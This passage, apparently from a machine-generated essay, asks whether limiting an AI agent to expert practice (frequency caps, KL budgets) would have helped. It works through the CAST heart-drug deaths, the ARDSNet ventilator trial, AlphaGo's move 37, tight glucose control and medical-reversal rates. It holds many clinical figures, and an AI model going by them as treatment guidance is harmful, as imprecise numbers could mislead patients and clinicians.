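Even with survival as the reward, confounding might have misled the agent. Cardiologists were more willing to treat patients with more serious heart disease, so a careful analyst could have blamed the disease for extra deaths among treated patients. The doctors faced the same difficulty. Of the 65 university cardiologists surveyed in *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, 98% had seen a patient's irregular heartbeat get worse on these kinds of drugs. They knew the drugs could do harm, but without a comparison group they could not tell how often.

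Limiting how often an agent could prescribe the drugs would have reduced the harm. Suppose doctors were giving encainide or flecainide to a quarter of such patients. At the excess risk found in CAST, the drugs would have caused about 1.2 extra deaths per 100 patients, treated or not. An agent that gave them to every patient would have caused about 4.8, and an agent limited to twice the doctors' rate would have caused at most about 2.4.

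A limit based on the drugs' official labels would have done even better. Maloney writes that the FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. The labels therefore did not cover patients without symptoms, although doctors gave the drugs to many of them.

CAST tested a third drug, moricizine, which did not look dangerous in 1989. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that the trial stopped testing the drug in August 1991 because of excess deaths. Moricizine was still experimental in 1989, so a limit based on ordinary practice would have kept an agent from switching patients to it.

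### Large breaths on ventilators

The ventilator guideline that den Hengst and colleagues used as a hard limit came from a trial by the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals. ARDS stands for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) describes breaths of 10 to 15 ml per kilogram of body weight as the traditional approach. The trial compared breaths of 12 ml and 6 ml per kilogram, using the body weight predicted from a patient's height and sex. It enrolled 861 patients at ten centres and stopped early, according to Wiki Journal Club's *ARDSNet*. Arroliga, in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome*, reports that 31.0% of patients died with the small breaths and 39.8% with the large ones, or about one extra death for every 11 patients given large breaths.

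Whether a limit based on practice would have permitted the small breaths depends on how often doctors were already using them. Before the researchers assigned them a volume, patients at the network's hospitals were getting 10.3 ml/kg on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the volumes followed a bell curve, doctors were giving about 2% of patients roughly 6 ml/kg (5.5 to 6.5), 5% roughly 7, and 14% roughly 12.

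A rule that required support from 5% of clinicians would therefore have excluded 6 ml/kg, the setting that saved lives, and permitted 12 ml/kg, at which more patients died. It would barely have allowed 7 ml/kg, which might have brought much of the benefit, but nobody tested that. With a KL budget of 2 nats, an agent could have given every patient 12 ml/kg, but could have given 6 ml/kg to only about two-thirds of them, with the rest treated in the doctors' usual proportions. These figures assume that the doctors' settings followed a bell curve, and real practice may have had more patients at the low end. They also come from the hospitals that ran the trial, which may not have been typical.

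The agent might not have chosen the small breaths anyway. Baigorri's *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volume Reduces ARDS Mortality* lists earlier trials beside this one. In a trial of 116 patients, 46.6% died with small breaths and 37.9% with larger ones. In a trial of 52, the figures were 50% and 46%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but an agent that relied on them would have picked the wrong setting.

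The trial shows that 12 ml/kg is worse than 6. Doctors at the time averaged about 10, which the trial did not test, so it proves less about ordinary practice than people often assume. It seems likely that some patients died because of that practice, but the trial does not show how many, if any. OHRP later asked why the trial had no group in the range of 7 to 11 ml/kg, which may have been the most common range at the time. The ARDSNet investigators replied that when they designed the trial in 1995, there were two different recommended approaches to setting the volume. Crawshaw's *ARDSNetwork Mechanical Ventilation Trial Still Making Waves* reports critics' claim that the large-breath group was itself harmful.

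### A move that human players avoided

In these medical cases, at least a few experts were already using the better option. The best-known example of a good action that experts almost never took comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to some professional commentators. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match by four games to one.

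None of the stricter limits would have allowed the move. Choosing it with certainty means a divergence of 9.2 nats from human play, and an agent that could make a move at most 10 times as often as humans would have played it once in 1,000 such positions. AlphaGo did learn from people at first. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a model to predict human moves from about 30 million positions. But they used its predictions to decide which moves to examine first, not which moves to permit, so the program could play an unlikely move if the search found that it worked well.

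The figure of 1 in 10,000 was also a prediction, not a count of what experts do. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a 78th move that AlphaGo had rated equally unlikely. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. A limit based on a model of experts can therefore exclude actions that real experts would take, including some that may be brilliant.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to judge how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Moves improved significantly after programs overtook people. Players also made more moves that were new for the position, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past. Some of the improvement may come from memorising what programs play,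 and the study cannot isolate the effect of one match. But the results suggest that professionals had shared some mistaken ideas about good play.

A permitted set built from games in 2021 would therefore be wider, and probably better, than one built from games in 2015. But if every program had been restricted to the 2015 set, professionals would have had much less to learn from. Letting programs depart from accepted play was practical and low-risk in Go because the rules define who wins, a program can play millions of games against itself, and a bad move only loses a game.

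### When the older practice was safer

Blood sugar often rises in people who are critically ill. Until 2001, doctors mostly tolerated this unless the level became very high. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, 2001) then reported a trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive-care unit in Leuven, Belgium. One group got enough insulin to hold blood sugar at 80–110 mg/dL, and the other generally got insulin only when blood sugar exceeded 215 mg/dL. In intensive care, 4.6% of the first group died, compared with 8.0% of the second. Guidelines began to recommend tight control, and many hospitals adopted it.

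*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR investigators, 2009) reported the opposite result from a trial about four times as large, conducted at 42 hospitals. Of the patients with a target of 81–108 mg/dL, 27.5% died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those with a target of 180 or less. That is one extra death for about every 38 patients given the lower target. Blood sugar fell to a dangerous level (40 mg/dL or below) in 6.8% of the patients with the lower target and 0.5% of the others.

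An agent free to follow the best evidence would probably have adopted tight glucose control in 2002, since the Leuven trial was randomised and its result was statistically significant. Limiting the agent to practice from before 2001 would have prevented this, and the delay in acting on new evidence would have saved lives.

The protection depends on the date of the records, though. By 2005, tight control was common enough that a limit built from recent practice would have permitted it. NICE-SUGAR supports moderate control, but it doesn't prove that the older practice was best. Its comparison group started insulin at a lower blood sugar level than the Leuven comparison group did, so the trial isn't evidence for leaving high blood sugar untreated.

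### What separates the cases

| Case | Who already used the better option? | Effect of a limit based on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Most units used higher targets | Blocks the low target only if the rule covers whole target ranges |
| Heart drugs | About half of cardiologists gave no rhythm drug | Permits both the harmful and the safe choice |
| Ventilators | Doctors gave about 2% of patients such small breaths | Probably blocks the better setting |
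| Move 37 | Almost nobody | Blocks the move |
| Blood sugar | Most doctors before 2001 | Blocks the harmful target if the records are old enough |

Whether enough experts avoided a harmful practice matters more than how common the practice was. Many cardiologists prescribed the drugs tested in CAST, but an agent could have refused to prescribe them and stayed within the spread of expert disagreement. An agent managing ventilators would have needed permission to do what doctors did for 1 patient in 50, even if it had perfect knowledge.

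However, permission to depart from accepted practice would not have been enough. In the oxygen, heart and ventilator cases, the evidence available before the large trials was confounded or too sparse, and some of it supported the wrong conclusion. The tight-glucose case shows that even one favourable trial can be a poor reason to depart from established practice. AlphaGo had a much better reason for its unusual move, because it could test its judgement against the rules of the game.

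### How often trials overturn accepted practice

In *A Comprehensive Review of Randomized Clinical Trials in Three Medical Journals Reveals 396 Medical Reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) report finding 396 medical reversals in more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading medical journals. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than an older alternative. Heart disease was the most common field, with 20% of the reversals, and drugs were the most common type of treatment, with 33%.

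This is about 13% of the trials, but it does not mean experts are wrong 13% of the time, because many of the trials tested new treatments and could not have produced a reversal. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, gives a better comparison. Of 363 articles in one journal that tested an established practice, 40% contradicted it, 38% supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

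The 40% figure is not the error rate of medicine as a whole. It could be too high, because researchers rarely spend millions on testing a practice that nobody doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. It could also be too low, because doctors may refuse to randomise patients when they are sure of a treatment, even if they are wrong. Many reversals also concern treatments that were useless or wasteful rather than deadly, and the trial that overturns a practice can itself be mistaken.

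Famous cases are an even more selective sample. People remember CAST because the drugs more than doubled the death rate, and move 37 because AlphaGo won, but few remember the trials that confirmed existing practice or the strange moves by weaker Go programs that lost. Like move 37, the rebuilt AI Clinician's advice to give extra fluid to a recovering heart patient was something hardly any expert would do, but it would probably have hurt her.
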